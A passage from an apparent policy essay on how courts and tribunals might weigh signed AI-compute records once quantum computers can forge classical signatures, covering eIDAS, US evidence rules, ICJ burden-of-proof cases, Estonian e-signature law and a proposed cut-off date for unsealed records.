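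The presumption covers the record's date, but not whether the compute total is correct. It also gives the GPU's own signature no special legal status, because eIDAS reserves the strongest legal effects for signatures and seals with a qualified certificate, which an attestation key doesn't have. A 2024 amendment added a similar presumption of integrity and origin for documents in qualified archives, which lasts as long as the archive preserves them.

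Article 41 does not say that a qualified timestamp loses its presumption when its signature algorithm is broken. But after the break date, an opponent could argue that a token with a classical signature is a forgery and so was never a qualified timestamp. A court would probably want other evidence that the provider had issued the token, such as the provider's log or a later renewal.

US federal courts initially apply a lower standard. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering a record needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is what the party claims. One way to meet this standard is to show that the system that produced the record gives accurate results. Since December 2017, Rule 902 has also let a qualified person certify a machine-generated record, or a copy identified by its hash, in writing instead of testifying in court. The jury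 then decides how much weight the record deserves.

A court would rarely exclude a record merely because it could have been forged. In *United States v. Bonallo* (1988), a federal appeals court held that the possibility of alteration was not enough to show that computer data were untrustworthy. Another part of Rule 901 makes documents easier to authenticate once they are 20 years old, if they don't look suspicious and come from a place where one would expect to find them. The March 2027 record would reach that age in 2047, when its P-384 signature might no longer prove anything.

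A dispute between governments would probably go to an international tribunal or a body set up by the agreement. The International Court of Justice has few formal rules about which evidence it may consider and decides for itself how much each item is worth. It could therefore accept an unsealed record and give it little weight. Normally the party that asserts a fact has to prove it, but the court has relaxed this rule in two situations that resemble compute disputes:

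- In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), British warships had hit mines in Albanian waters. The court allowed Britain to rely more freely on indirect evidence, because Albania controlled the place where direct proof would be found.
- In the *Diallo* case (2010), the court said that it could not generally expect a claimant to prove that a government had failed to follow a procedure, since the government could usually show that it had.

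In a territorial dispute with Bahrain at the International Court of Justice, Qatar filed 82 documents that Bahrain called forgeries, and in 1998 Qatar said it would no longer rely on them. Experts could examine the physical documents for signs of forgery. A signature forged with a quantum computer would show no such signs, so experts would have to look for errors in the rest of the record.

### Who should bear the burden of proof

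Suppose an agreement required the company to seal its records, but the company did not do so. In 2038 a former employee publishes an unsealed record that shows 2×10^25 operations, and the company says that anyone with a quantum computer could have forged it.

One possible rule would require the accuser, as is usual, to prove that the record is genuine. This would protect an innocent company from a rival government's forgery, and the accuser knows more about where the file came from. But after the break date, a company could plausibly deny any damaging record it had failed to seal, so a company planning to cheat would have an obvious reason to neglect its archive.

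The opposite rule would make the company prove forgery. Sealing takes a few seconds of computing a year, and only the company could have made sure it happened, so it seems fair for the company to bear the consequences of a missing seal. However, a good quantum forgery leaves no trace in the signature, so an innocent company that had carelessly missed some seals might be unable to defend itself. Rival governments would also know which companies to target.

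Estonian law is a useful model for something in between. A court presumes that a digitally signed document is authentic, and the supposed signer has to point to specific circumstances that suggest otherwise. Mets and Parsovs describe a woman who escaped liability for a loan guarantee because her former partner admitted using her card and the two contracts had been signed within two minutes of each other, about the time needed to swap cards. In another case, a borrower said she had given her card and PIN to an acquaintance, but the court held her liable for 16 loans, partly because the money had reached her bank account.

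For compute records, the burden could shift in two steps. The accuser would first need some evidence besides the signature, such as electricity use that fits the higher total or proof that the former employee had access. The company would then have to produce its logs for the same period. A complete series of sealed logs might clear the company, but if it had no sealed logs, the tribunal could count that against it.

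This gives companies a good reason to seal everything, since sealed logs are also their best defence against an invented record. The main drawback is that the tribunal would have to decide how much outside evidence is enough, which makes the result less predictable. The tribunal should also distinguish deliberate neglect from an accident. Similarly, when a party loses electronic evidence it should have kept, US federal courts can presume the evidence was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it.

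If the company instead offers an unsealed record to clear itself, it should have to support the record with other evidence, because it had the duty to seal the record and the strongest motive to forge it.

### A cut-off date agreed in advance

An agreement could avoid some of these arguments by setting a date after which an unsealed classical signature no longer counts as proof. Nobody would then have to prove when a secret quantum computer first existed, and companies would have a clear deadline for sealing old records. The best time to choose the date is before any dispute, when no government knows whom the rule will help. NIST has similarly set dates for removing quantum-vulnerable algorithms from its standards, but those dates don't determine which old records people should believe.

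One objection to a cut-off date is that any date will be wrong. If the break comes before the cut-off, people will trust records forged and sealed between the two. If it comes later, the rule will weaken genuine records for no reason. A cut-off at the end of 2030 would fall two years before the earliest of the four illustrative dates for P-384. That margin seems sensible, but it can't guarantee safety against a secret break.

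An absolute rule can also do a lot of damage. In 2015 Estonia's Supreme Court treated a judge's invalid digital signature on an arrest warrant as no signature at all and held that the ruling had to be annulled, although nobody seems to have doubted that the judge made it. An equally strict rule in a compute agreement might exclude a genuine record because an archive missed the deadline by a week. A warning like Estonia's SHA-1 label would be better, because it would prompt the tribunal to look for supporting evidence without excluding the record.

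The rule would be easiest to abuse if it applied equally to a company and to those using its records against it. A company with a record of 2×10^25 operations could leave it unsealed until the cut-off passed and then declare it worthless. The cut-off should therefore stop a company from relying on records it failed to seal, but still let others use those records against it if they have supporting evidence.

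The agreement would also need a way to bring the date forward. If researchers publicly broke a shorter curve key in 2029, for example, the members could order companies to seal all remaining classical records within 30 days. Requiring a unanimous vote would let a government with a secret quantum computer block the order, so a minority of members should be able to trigger it. A false alarm would create a few days of extra work for the archives.
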